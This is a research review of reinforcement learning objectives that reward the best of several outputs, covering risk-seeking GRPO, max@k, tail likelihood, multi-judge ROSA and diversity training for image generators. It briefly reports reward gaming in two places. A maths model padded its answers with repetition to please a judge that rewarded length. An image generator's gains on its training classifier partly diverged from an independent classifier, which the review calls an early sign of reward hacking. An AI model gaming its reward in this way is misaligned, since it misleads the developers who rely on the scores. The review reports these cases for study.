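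A very large β slows learning. In the four-output example, β = 20 gives advantages of about −0.05 for the lower three outputs and +0.15 for the best. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at a fixed learning rate, increasing β beyond some threshold makes each update raise the best action's probability by less. A higher learning rate could compensate for the smaller advantages, but the outputs that score 0.2 and 0.6 would still get almost the same advantage.

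### Six mathematics benchmarks

The main experiments train five language models and test them on six sets of competition-style problems. The table gives averages over the six sets for the models with complete results. Each cell gives pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that succeed, followed by pass@32.

| Generator and training problems | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
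| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO raises pass@32 by 1.6 to 5 points over GRPO and usually raises pass@1 as well. Five of the six test sets have only 30 or 40 problems, so one problem can move a set's pass@32 by about three points, but the gains are consistent across generators. With hundreds of attempts each, RS-GRPO did better than GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but did not beat the untrained generator.

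RS-GRPO is a compromise between pass@1 and pass@k, and some methods that train directly on pass@k got a higher pass@32. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the DeepMath problems, two of them reached 51.0 and 49.8, compared with 48.3 for RS-GRPO, but their pass@1 was about two points lower.

Jiang and colleagues also compared β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8. Models trained with larger values solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. They recommend β = 2, which gave most of the gain in pass@32 and improved pass@1 by one or two points on the 7-billion-parameter math model. Starting with a high β and lowering it later, or using a higher β for harder problems, did not improve pass@1 over a constant β of 2.

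### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Variation in the quality of a generator's outputs is useful if somebody will pick the best one, which is what max@k measures. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of ten is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose one generator's stories average 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The first is better for a reader who gets one story. The two are about equal for a reader who can choose from four drafts, and with ten the expected best is 7.8 for the first and 8.0 for the second.

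One way to train on the best of a group is to give each output credit for the amount by which it raises the group's maximum:

credit = best score in the group − best score without this output

In the four-output example, removing the output that scored 0.9 lowers the maximum to 0.6, so its leave-one-out credit is 0.3. Removing any other output leaves the maximum unchanged, so the other three get zero credit and contribute nothing to the update. This is a significant waste when each output is a long story.

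The credit is also never negative, even after Walder and Karkhanis made it less sparse by averaging it over all subsets of k outputs within a larger group. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter math model with this method, it scored 16.7 on pass@1 and 36.6 on pass@32, both lower than with GRPO. They attribute the poor results to the lack of negative credit, which led the generator to lose variety quickly.

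Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, fix this by subtracting a baseline so that the advantages in each group sum to zero. The obvious baseline, the average credit of the other outputs, would bias the gradient because each of those credits depends on a comparison with the output in question. Their baseline recomputes the other outputs' credits as if this output did not exist. The result has a simple reading:

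advantage = average best score of k-output subsets that include this output − average best score of those that exclude it

The change reduced gradient variance by an average of 77.4 percent on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It improved pass@256 over Walder and Karkhanis's method across five mathematics benchmarks, by 2.4 percent on that model and 5.2 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The same counting of subsets works for other parts of the score distribution. *OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scores in each subset and lets the developer choose the weight on each rank. Putting all the weight on the top rank gives max@k, and spreading it over the top ranks approximates an upper-tail mean. Putting it all on one intermediate rank approximates a quantile of the output scores, not of reader ratings.

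The table applies several rules to the four outputs. The scale differs between rows, so only the proportions within a row are comparable.

| Training rule | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | −0.35 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| Exponential utility, β = 4 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.39 |
| Best of 4, leave-one-out credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Best of 3, averaged credit | 0 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.33 |
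| Best of 3, with baseline | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Average of top 2 of 3, with baseline | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.18 |

In mathematics training, Parmas and colleagues found that averaging the top two of four outputs, which softens the penalty on the runner-up, worked better than using only the best of four. Pass@1 rose by 5.7 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@256 rose by 2.6 points on the first model and hardly changed on the second. Enlarging the subsets from four to six lowered pass@1 and raised pass@256. In a separate test with a known gradient, larger subsets matched an exact tail average more closely but made the estimates noisier. A developer aiming at the very top of the scale therefore has to generate more outputs per prompt or accept less stable training.

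Rank weights can also apply one criterion to the best samples in a group and another to the worst. Parmas and colleagues rewarded correctness in the top two of four solutions and penalized length in the longest two. This shortened the solutions with little loss of accuracy, while GRPO with the sum of the two rewards collapsed into short, poor answers. A story generator could use the same design to reward originality in its best drafts and penalize incoherence in its worst, though nobody has shown that the result transfers to stories.

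### Graded scores in code

Programming comes closer to fiction in one respect, since a program that passes seven of ten tests can get partial credit. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter code model with ordinary GRPO and measured how often it completely solved held-out CodeContests problems. Pass@1 rose from 21.1 to 25.7 percent with partial credit, but fell to 9.2 percent when only programs that passed every test earned a reward.

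They then trained the same model on max@k with graded scores. GRPO usually reuses each batch of outputs for several updates, and after the first update those outputs come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Their method corrects for this by weighting each subset according to how much more or less probable its outputs have become. An exact correction would take too much computation, so they use an approximation that is accurate when the model has changed little. The table shows max@128, the expected share of tests passed by the best of 128 programs.

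| Training | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
| Averaged credit, never negative | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.484 |
| Same objective, standardized in each group | 0.693 | 0.579 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.673 |
| With correction for outdated outputs | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

On all five benchmarks, training with the averaged credit lowered the best-of-128 score, even though it was meant to improve max@k. Changing only how the method standardizes the credit reversed most of the decline. Together with the results of Takashiro and colleagues, this suggests that the details of the estimator can matter as much as the choice of objective.

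The advantage over ordinary training is smaller than it appears in the table. With the same number of updates per batch, GRPO on the mean score reached 0.701 on CodeContests and 0.608 on LiveCodeBench. After four passes through the training data instead of one, it reached 0.627 on LiveCodeBench, while the corrected max@k method reached 0.616 after one pass.

### Tail likelihood

Every max@k method requires a choice of k. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by considering all possible bars at once. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean is the area under the curve that gives the chance of clearing each bar τ. Their method, TailRL, takes the logarithm of that chance first:

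TailRL objective = ∫ ln P(s(y) > τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of exceeding a high threshold from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as raising the chance of exceeding a lower one from 40 to 80 percent. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that the objective's gradient is the sum of the max@k gradients for every k, each weighted by 1/k.

For each reward threshold, the credit rule splits one unit of credit equally among the outputs that exceed it. In the four-output example, all four share the range from 0 to 0.2, the top three share the range from 0.2 to 0.5, the top two share the next 0.1, and the best output gets the final 0.3. The totals are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50. Subtracting their average gives advantages of about −0.18, −0.08, −0.03 and +0.28. Every output contributes to the update, and the calculation uses no exponentials. A group of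 N outputs covers only the terms up to about k = N, so a larger group changes the objective as well as reducing noise.

TailRL helped most when good outputs were rare at the start. In text mazes, the initial generator found a shortest path between 0.01 and 1 percent of the time. Training on the mean was unreliable at the low end of that range, but TailRL still learned. In a task that required clicking the right element on a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, had similar success rates with one attempt. But TailRL needed eight attempts with a 3-billion-parameter model, and four with a 7-billion-parameter one, to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024. In a task that required drawing a box around an object in an image, TailRL with 16 outputs per image beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.

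The most suggestive result for creative work comes from a task in which the generator rewrites a slow program to make it faster. A wrong program scores zero and a correct one scores its speedup, so copying the input reliably scores 1. Before training, 74.4 percent of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster. Generators trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. Over 98 percent of their programs were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts had an average speedup of 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO. Training with TailRL led to more wrong programs, but the best of 1,024 attempts had an average speedup of 7.7.

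TailRL also had the highest *mean* reward in training, 2.92 against just under 1. The mean was therefore a reasonable objective here, but GRPO and RLOO, which try to maximize it, failed to reach a much better generator because the safe choice was so much easier to learn. A story generator that has settled on one dependable plot might be in the same position, and a risk-seeking objective could help it find something better. However, if each story has a single fixed score, the ideal generator would still repeat its best work.

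### Hard and easy prompts

When outputs are scored only as right or wrong, all these objectives give the correct outputs to a prompt one shared advantage and the wrong outputs another. The objectives can differ only in how heavily they weight each prompt. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expresses such methods as a weight on each prompt that depends on p, the generator's chance of success. The table extends this comparison to the other objectives.

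| Objective | Weight | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 1 / √(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | (e^β − 1) / (β(1 + p(e^β − 1))) | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| pass@4 | 4(1 − p)³ | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Tail likelihood | 1 / p | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The mathematics results for RS-GRPO are therefore evidence about putting more weight on hard problems. They don't test the effect in the four-output example, where β changed which outputs training rewarded for a single prompt. That effect requires graded scores, which a reward model for stories would normally give. The experiments on code and screen clicking use graded scores, so they are more relevant here.

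The table also shows why RS-GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. With right-or-wrong scores, dividing would rescale every prompt's advantages to those of ordinary GRPO and cancel the effect of β.

Under pass@4, the weight on easy prompts almost disappears. In a group of 16 attempts with fewer than four failures, every subset of four contains a success, so no output changes the score and the gradient is zero. Jiang and colleagues consider this a defect and blame it for the lower pass@1 of such methods. The exponential objective still gives a signal as long as at least one attempt fails. Matrenok and colleagues found the same shift toward hard prompts in their formula for the optimum under pass@k, but they consider it a benefit because it stops the generator from narrowing its output on problems it can already solve. For fiction, the better view depends on whether the developer values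 reliability or variety more on familiar prompts.

Their experiments show that k can control the trade-off between success on a single attempt and success over several. They trained two generators on school competition problems and tested them on the 2026 AIME, a harder contest. Training with k = 1 usually gave the largest gain for a single attempt, but the gain shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually gave a smaller single-attempt gain, but these generators overtook the k = 1 versions with more attempts. Results on programming problems with graded scores followed the same pattern.

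Matrenok and colleagues also avoid comparing several new outputs in every update. Before training, they sample a fixed set of outputs from the starting model and use the scores to calculate how much weight to give each prompt. Each update then needs only one new output per prompt. Their method matched the validation results of Walder and Karkhanis's method, and the preparation added at most 5 percent to the training time. It could save considerable time when training on long stories.

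### Keeping exponentials under control

Exponentials can become too large for a computer to store. With scores out of ten and β = 10, a perfect score becomes e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, which exceeds the common 32-bit format's limit of about 3.4 × 10^38. RS-GRPO can avoid this overflow because it uses only ratios of exponentials within a group. Subtracting the group's highest score from every score before taking exponentials leaves those ratios unchanged and keeps each exponential at or below 1. With scores from 0 to 1 and the recommended β of 2, the largest exponential is about 7.4, so overflow isn't a risk even without the subtraction.

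The problem is more serious when a second network has to learn the exponentials, as in methods that predict future reward at every step of a long task. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) shows this on a simulated pole-balancing task. With positive β, the predictions and gradients became orders of magnitude too large, and with negative β they nearly vanished. Direct training succeeded at only one of the four β values tested.

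To fix this, they train the network to predict the logarithm of the exponential value. They also rescale the gradients within each batch and clip the largest ones. With these changes, training succeeded at all four values. The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models, but the result would matter for a story generator that estimates reader reactions chapter by chapter. If each story receives a single score at the end, the simpler group formula is enough.

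### A "quantile" that ranks outputs

The name of one method invites confusion with quantiles of reader ratings. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), replace each output's score with its rank among the starting model's outputs for the same prompt:

rank(y) = share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher than y

If a reward model predicts a mean of 5.9 for story B, and 60 percent of the starting model's stories score 5.9 or less, B's rank is 0.6. Story A, with a predicted mean of 6.5, ranks at least as high. To favor B, a developer would have to score each story by something like its predicted 80th percentile and then rank those scores.

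The reason for using ranks is mathematical. The formula for the optimal generator under a KL penalty of weight λ gives exact probabilities only after division by a constant that makes them sum to one. For a language model, that constant is normally too hard to calculate. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, as long as ties are rare, and this gives the constant exactly:

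λ · (exp(1/λ) − 1)

QRPO can train on single outputs, old or new, by fitting each one's probability to a known target. At λ = 0.1, the target makes the starting model's best outputs about ten times as probable, and a model that matched the target exactly would draw about 86 percent of its outputs from the starting model's top fifth. On programming problems, QRPO raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9 to 32.7 percent, while DPO, a widely used method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, reached 30.2 percent. QRPO also did well on chat benchmarks. These results support QRPO as an efficient way to train on a score, but the score can be as conventional as a mean rating.

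Sun and colleagues use "quantile" in yet another sense, to mean a prompt's rank by success rate among all the training prompts. Their method weights each prompt according to that rank.

### Pass@k and diversity

Pass@k can rise without any new kind of solution, though papers often present a higher pass@k as evidence of more diverse output. Suppose a generator can solve a problem in only one way and succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts. Its pass@32 is 48 percent. If training raises the success rate of that same method to 10 percent, pass@32 rises to 97 percent.

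Pass@k also depends on how successes are spread across problems. A generator that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@32 of 50 percent. One that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@32 of almost 100 percent. The second generator's solutions vary in whether they are correct, but the correct ones could all be identical.

For more direct evidence, Jiang and colleagues counted the distinct final answers among 1,024 attempts at each problem. RS-GRPO produced more than GRPO, which they interpret as more diverse reasoning. But each of these competition problems has only one correct answer, so any additional answers are wrong, except where RS-GRPO found the correct answer to a problem that GRPO never solved. Their breakdown by problem is more informative. About 8 percent of problems went from no successes under GRPO to a success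 rate of up to 40 percent under RS-GRPO, while 3 percent moved the other way. RS-GRPO also became less reliable on some easy problems. Entropy, a measure of how widely the generator spreads its probability, was lowest at β = 0 but did not rise steadily with β.

Matrenok and colleagues regard pass@k and max@k as the best practical proxies for diverse reasoning, but caution that gains on them don't prove that a generator has found strategies beyond those of its starting model. These proxies would be weaker still in fiction, because ten versions of one plot can differ widely in score. Detecting the repetition requires comparing the stories with one another, which none of these objectives does.

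## Training experiments with conflicting judges and with images

Training with a single score per output can't serve two readers whose tastes conflict. Several experiments from 2026 keep different judges' scores separate. The judges in these experiments are fixed scoring rules or models, not people.

### Two judges with opposite preferences

GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on a task where averaging the judges' scores destroys all the information. ROSA draws a judge at random and keeps only the score of the output that this judge rates highest. In the task, a small network reads three whole numbers and writes five more. One judge gives +1 if all five have the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other judge gives the reverse scores. The two scores average zero for every possible output, so the network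 learned nothing from ordinary training. Multiplying the average by a diversity bonus didn't help, because the product is still zero.

ROSA did learn. Suppose a group contains one all-odd output, one all-even output and two mixtures. For the judge that favors odd numbers, removing the all-odd output lowers the best score from 1 to 0, so that output receives a credit of 1. The all-even output gets the same credit from the other judge, and the mixtures get none. The −1 that each consistent output gets from the opposing judge has no effect, because another output in the group satisfies that judge. After training, a single output satisfied a given judge about half the time. A softer version of ROSA, which gives some credit to outputs other than the best, also balanced the two preferences.

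Half the outputs score +1 and half score −1, so a judge that sees only one output gives an average score of zero, the same as for a mixture. A judge that can choose between two outputs has a 75 percent chance of finding one it favors, and the better of the two scores 0.5 on average.

### Four preferred lengths

The next experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 7,500 mathematics problems with four equally weighted judges. Each judge accepts only correct answers in its own range of lengths: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Averaging the judges' scores gives every correct answer 0.25, whatever its length. Under ordinary training, most answers had between 400 and 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges without lowering overall accuracy.

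The variety was sometimes shallow. GX-Chen and colleagues print two of the trained model's answers to one short exercise with complex numbers. The first is 196 characters long. The second is 4,245 because it repeats the same two-step calculation several times and restates what complex numbers are used for. The judge rewarded length, and the model added padding. A judge that favored long stories could easily have the same effect.

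### A panel with wrong judges

ROSA can also treat judges as competing guesses about what is correct. In one mathematics experiment, each problem has a panel of eight judges, and each judge accepts only answers that match its own target. Six, three or one of the targets are correct, and the generator isn't told which. Two of the baselines penalize disagreement by training on either the lowest of the eight scores or the average minus the standard deviation. The table shows the reward for a correct answer if all the judges with wrong targets reject it.

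| Correct judges | Average | Lowest score | Average − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.21 |

An answer that every judge rejects scores 0 in all three columns. Training on the lowest score therefore gives correct answers no advantage, even with six good judges. With three or fewer good judges, subtracting the standard deviation ranks a correct answer below one that every judge rejects. As expected, ROSA handled the noise better than either baseline. It also did better than ordinary training on the average score, and it had a higher pass@k on the 2025 AIME.

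ROSA's gain over ordinary training may come from rewarding the best of several attempts rather than from keeping the judges separate. If the generator almost never hits the wrong judges' targets, only the correct judges give a reward, and ROSA's objective becomes pass@k multiplied by a constant. Best-of-several training on the panel's *average* score would then have the same objective, but GX-Chen and colleagues did not include that baseline.

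A model is unlikely to reach the correct answer to a mathematics problem by accident, but it may easily get a high score from a flawed judge of fiction. ROSA cannot distinguish a faulty judge from one with a minority taste. If eight reward models each have a different favorite, and one of them overrates repetitive prose, then by the theorem for equal audiences an eighth of the ideal output would be repetitive prose.

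A smaller test compared ROSA with an entropy bonus. It used six scoring curves, weighted from 10 to 30 percent, that each favored a different answer over parts of the range. With a weak bonus, the generator stayed on the curves with the most weight. With a strong one, it also produced answers that no curve favored. ROSA covered all six curves and produced more output for those with more weight.

### Random weights on several criteria

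Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, rewards a set of answers for its best score under random weightings of several criteria. In the experiments, the model writes three answers in one sequence, and the reward is the set's best score averaged over 100 weightings.

One test task is a maze with gold near one corner, diamonds near another, and too few steps to visit both. The others are answering questions that require combining several documents, following chains of clues about hidden entities, and calling software tools. Each cell below gives the expected best score among 3 answers, then among 30. All scores use the fixed weighting that GRPO trained on, not VPO's random weightings.

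| Training | Maze | Documents | Entity chains | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.341 / 0.714 | 0.310 / 0.423 | 0.081 / 0.153 | 0.112 / 0.123 |
| GRPO | 0.432 / 0.432 | 0.711 / 0.728 | 0.212 / 0.236 | 0.921 / 0.925 |
| max@k on the fixed weighting | 0.526 / 0.577 | 0.757 / 0.802 | 0.206 / 0.237 | 0.940 / 0.954 |
| Three answers per sequence, fixed weighting | 0.420 / 0.436 | 0.599 / 0.633 | 0.210 / 0.267 | 0.861 / 0.905 |
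| VPO | 0.512 / 0.593 | 0.742 / 0.832 | 0.213 / 0.279 | 0.897 / 0.952 |

After GRPO training, the best of 30 maze routes was no better than the best of 3, because the routes for a given maze nearly all earned the same scores. Among the trained generators, VPO has the highest best-of-30 score on three tasks and nearly ties for it on the fourth. With only 3 answers, max@k beats VPO on three of the four tasks. Writing several answers in one sequence isn't enough by itself, as the fourth row shows. On the maze, the untrained model's best of 30 beats that of every trained model, so training made single routes better but lost some of the best ones.

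GRPO solved more programming problems with a single attempt, but VPO overtook it as attempts increased. On 32 of the hardest problems, the best of 30 programs passed an average of 44 percent of the tests with VPO and 26 percent with GRPO.

In the experiment closest to creative work, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also trained on general chat prompts, with five scores from the reward model ArmoRM: overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The five scores rose and fell almost together, so changing their weights hardly changed which response was best. VPO performed the same as or worse than methods that use a single score, although it gained the most from additional attempts. Separate scores for plot, prose and originality would help VPO just as little if a reward model gave each story nearly the same score on all three, even if readers disagreed about those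 qualities.

### The best image for each category

Image generators allow a more visible test. In multi-axis max@K, the objective that Onoda and colleagues propose, a fixed scoring rule rates every image on each of several target categories. The value of a batch of k images is

Σ over categories [ highest score in the batch for that category ]

Taking the maximum before the sum is essential. Suppose three images each score 0.8 for one color and 0.1 for each of two others. Adding up each image's scores first gives 1.0 for every image, so every batch of such images gets the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. Taking the best score for each color first gives 2.4 if the images are red, green and blue, but only 1.0 if all three are red.

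Suppose each image belongs to exactly one category, and falls in a given one with probability q. Then k independent images all miss that category with probability (1 − q)^k, so the chance that at least one falls in it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Summing this over the categories gives the expected number of categories in the batch. The expression is the same as ROSA's for equal audiences, with categories in place of readers. An even mix maximizes it when k is 2 or more.

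Onoda and colleagues first tested their training method, MultiMaxPO, on nine artificial categories with very unequal starting probabilities. Training with k = 1 left the proportions unchanged, while k of 4 or more made them almost equal. With k = 16, the rarest category went from 1 percent of the output to 11 percent, so its chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples rose from about 15 to 85 percent.

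They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, on seven color categories (red, green, blue, warm, cool, bright gray and dark gray). A formula uses an image's pixels to score it in each category, and the seven scores sum to one. During training they multiplied these scores by PickScore, a model's prediction of human preference, to discourage ugly images. For testing, they generated 12 images per prompt, took the best score for each color, and averaged those seven scores. Twelve identical images would get 1/7, or 0.143, whatever their color. The untrained model got 0.236, GRPO with each image scored alone got 0.227, and MultiMaxPO got 0.370. MultiMaxPO clearly achieves its objective, but a wider range of colors doesn't necessarily make a set of images better.

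### Perceived appearance

The main application is the range of people in generated portraits. The categories are five perceived races, or ten combinations of perceived race and gender. Onoda and colleagues trained on 1,080 prompts for a person's face and tested on 200 prompts that name an occupation, with 16 images for each. They measure balance with

balance = 1 − Σ |p − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

where p is a category's share of all the images and D is the number of categories. The score is 1 for equal shares and 0 if only one category appears. The balance scores in the table come from FairFace, a classifier that played no part in training. The last three columns are automatic quality measures from the five-category test.

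| Method | Balance, 5 categories | Balance, 10 combinations | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.494 | 0.530 | 0.784 | 5.42 | 0.222 |
| GRPO, each image scored alone | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.769 | 5.28 | 0.218 |
| GRPO, extra reward for rare categories | 0.561 | 0.592 | 0.784 | 5.43 | 0.222 |
| Weak Guidance (steering without training) | 0.738 | 0.707 | 0.733 | 5.51 | 0.156 |
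| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 5.56 | 0.225 |

MultiMaxPO improves balance the most, with no measured loss in quality. Weak Guidance improves balance almost as much, but its outputs match the prompts much less well.

Variety within a single prompt improved far less. The share of prompts whose 16 images included all five categories rose from 9 to 19 percent. If every prompt had the overall mix that MultiMaxPO produced, about 65 percent would have included all five. Much of the overall balance must therefore come from differences between prompts, with different occupations leaning toward different categories. A story generator could look varied in the same way if it wrote ghost stories for one prompt and romances for another, even though a reader who asked for ten drafts of one idea would get the same genre each time.

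The gains also depend on the prompts. With reworded occupation prompts, MultiMaxPO's lead over the rare-category version of GRPO shrank from 0.21 to between 0.06 and 0.08. On another image model, FLUX.1-dev, training for gender balance didn't transfer to occupation prompts. The model drew mostly women for the training prompts, so training pushed it toward men, but it already drew mostly men for the occupations. Training on other occupation prompts fixed this. The method can't add a category that the generator never produces, because no image would receive credit for it.

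No person rated any of these images. In a separate check, the classifier that supplied the training reward labeled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. Raising k from 5 to 13 increased that classifier's balance score from 0.66 to 0.70 but slightly lowered FairFace's, an early sign of reward hacking. Still, balance rose from 0.28 to 0.70 on images that all three of the study's evaluators labeled the same way, so the improvement isn't just an artifact of one classifier.

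Rewarding the best image in each category also leaves the remaining images unconstrained. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a minimum score for every image. Without any training, its method adjusts four images together as the model generates them, pushing low-scoring images toward higher scores and good images away from one another. On the SANA image model, the worst of four images scored 0.41 on average without steering. VASR, which steers only toward reward, raised this to 1.23 but returned four nearly identical images, with average visual difference falling from 0.71 to 0.05. The method of Zhai and colleagues reached 1.29 and kept the difference at 0.59. However, those scores come from the same reward model used for steering, and PickScore, which wasn't used for steering, hardly changed (21.93 to 21.97).

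### From named categories to groups of readers

Colors, answer lengths and appearance categories have names and scoring rules before training begins, but a developer would have to discover the groups of readers, which have neither.

In *One Size, Many Fits*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use clicks on advertising images to group users of a large shopping platform. They train a model to predict clicks from a user's attributes, the product and the image. For each product, they then cluster users whom the model represents similarly, choosing the number of clusters that separates them most cleanly. The resulting dataset has about 600,000 groups built from 40 million users. The groups have to change with the product because gender divides opinion about images of phones, while age matters more for shoes. A fixed list of audiences could also fail for fiction, since readers may divide differently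 over a horror story than over a comedy. But a click on an advertisement is a much weaker signal than a rating from somebody who has finished a story.

After finding the groups, Lu and colleagues tell the generator which group each image is for, so no single batch has to suit every group. This approach can also fail. In the maze task, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a generator with the desired weighting in its prompt, but it learned to ignore the weighting and had a best-of-3 score of 0.205, compared with 0.512 for VPO.

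Finding groups by taste requires many ratings from identifiable people. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces such a dataset for AI-generated images, with many raters per image and demographic information about the raters. A similar dataset for stories would cost more to build, because it takes longer to read a story than to look at an image.

With too few ratings, a developer will mistake random variation for differences in taste between audiences. Suppose all readers share one taste and rate story A 6.5 on average and story B 6.3, with a standard deviation of 2. If a developer divides them into groups at random and gets ten independent ratings of each story per group, a group will appear to prefer B about 41 percent of the time. With eight groups, three would typically appear to prefer B, and ROSA would reserve part of the generator's output for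 them.

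## Training experiments on stories and other creative text

Literature searches through December 2026 found no experiment that trained a generator of stories, jokes, lyrics or images on an upper quantile, a spread bonus or a delight probability calculated from several readers' ratings. One may exist, particularly for jokes and images, where the searches were less complete. The experiments described here are therefore indirect evidence. Most start from a single quality score for each work and then encourage variety, so they test whether a generator can produce a varied set of works, not whether training can produce more works that some readers love and others dislike.

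A lack of suitable ratings is only part of the reason. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), ten people rated the humor or suspense of each story, segment by segment, on a scale from 1 to 9. The study collected 6,190 ratings of 96 story versions and used the mean of the ten people's ratings as its human reference. The same ratings could have given a rough estimate of each version's delight probability.

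Other projects train for quality alone. *POLARIS* (2026) uses GRPO to teach small models to write long stories, which a language model judges using a rubric that penalizes predictability and cliché. It criticizes earlier reward models for reducing quality to one number, but GRPO also requires one number per story, so the rubric's separate marks still have to be combined. The storytelling method in *Rewarding Creativity* gives more weight to training examples on which the model is unsure or confidently wrong, but this weighting doesn't account for disagreement among readers. Its stories won 58.9 percent of comparisons with stories from a version that weighted all examples equally.

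### What an upvote counts

Several of these experiments take their quality signal from r/WritingPrompts, a forum on the website Reddit where people post ideas for stories and others reply with stories. Readers can vote each story up or down. On average,

upvotes = number of readers × share of readers who vote the story up

The share of readers who upvote a story resembles a delight probability, except that each reader decides how good a story must be to get an upvote. Suppose 100 people read both story A and story B. If they upvote stories they rate 9 or higher, B gets 30 upvotes and A gets none. If they upvote stories they rate 6 or higher, A gets 100 and B gets 50. Reddit's score also subtracts downvotes. If readers upvote at 9 or higher and downvote at 3 or lower, B scores −20 (30 upvotes minus 50 downvotes) and A scores 0, even though B gets all the upvotes.

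The number of readers can affect a story's upvote total more than its appeal does. If readers upvote any story they rate 6 or higher, B still gets more upvotes than A when it has more than twice as many readers. A total of 300 upvotes could come from 30 percent of 1,000 readers or 3 percent of 10,000.

*A Theory of Likes* (2024) analyzes a related ambiguity in an economic model of product ratings. In the model, some products are good for everyone, some are bad for everyone, and controversial ones satisfy only part of the public. When more people are willing to recommend controversial products, likes become more common, but each like is weaker evidence that a product is good for everyone. A developer looking for divisive stories has the reverse problem, because a story with broad, mild appeal could also get a large vote total.

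Vote totals may also favor familiar work. *Sameness Attracts, Novelty Disturbs, but Outliers Flourish in Fanfiction Online* (Jing, DeDeo and Ahn, 2019) compared the novelty of more than half a million works of fan fiction with the recognition they received. Readers generally preferred familiar works to novel ones, but some outliers did very well. A generator trained on average recognition would learn to write familiar stories, while one trained on the best of many attempts might still write some strange ones. The study compared recognition across works, so it doesn't show whether readers disagreed about any particular work.

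Researchers usually turn votes into pairs of better and worse stories. *StoryER* (2022) pairs stories that have at least 50 upvotes with stories for the same prompt that have no upvotes or a negative score. The wide gap removes many doubtful pairs, but a story without votes may simply have had few readers.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this in *LitBench*, which has 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from the forum. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvote totals differed by less than 25 percent. They kept a pair only if the winner was posted later than the loser, so that it had collected more votes in less time. They also balanced the lengths, because the longer story had won in 65 percent of the pairs. Small reward models trained without the timing rule reached at most about 65 percent accuracy on the test pairs. Those trained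 without length balancing reached 70 percent, but strongly tended to score longer stories higher.

With all the corrections, the best reward models picked the story with more votes 78 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model that Fein and colleagues tried as a judge, did so 73 percent of the time. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 percent.

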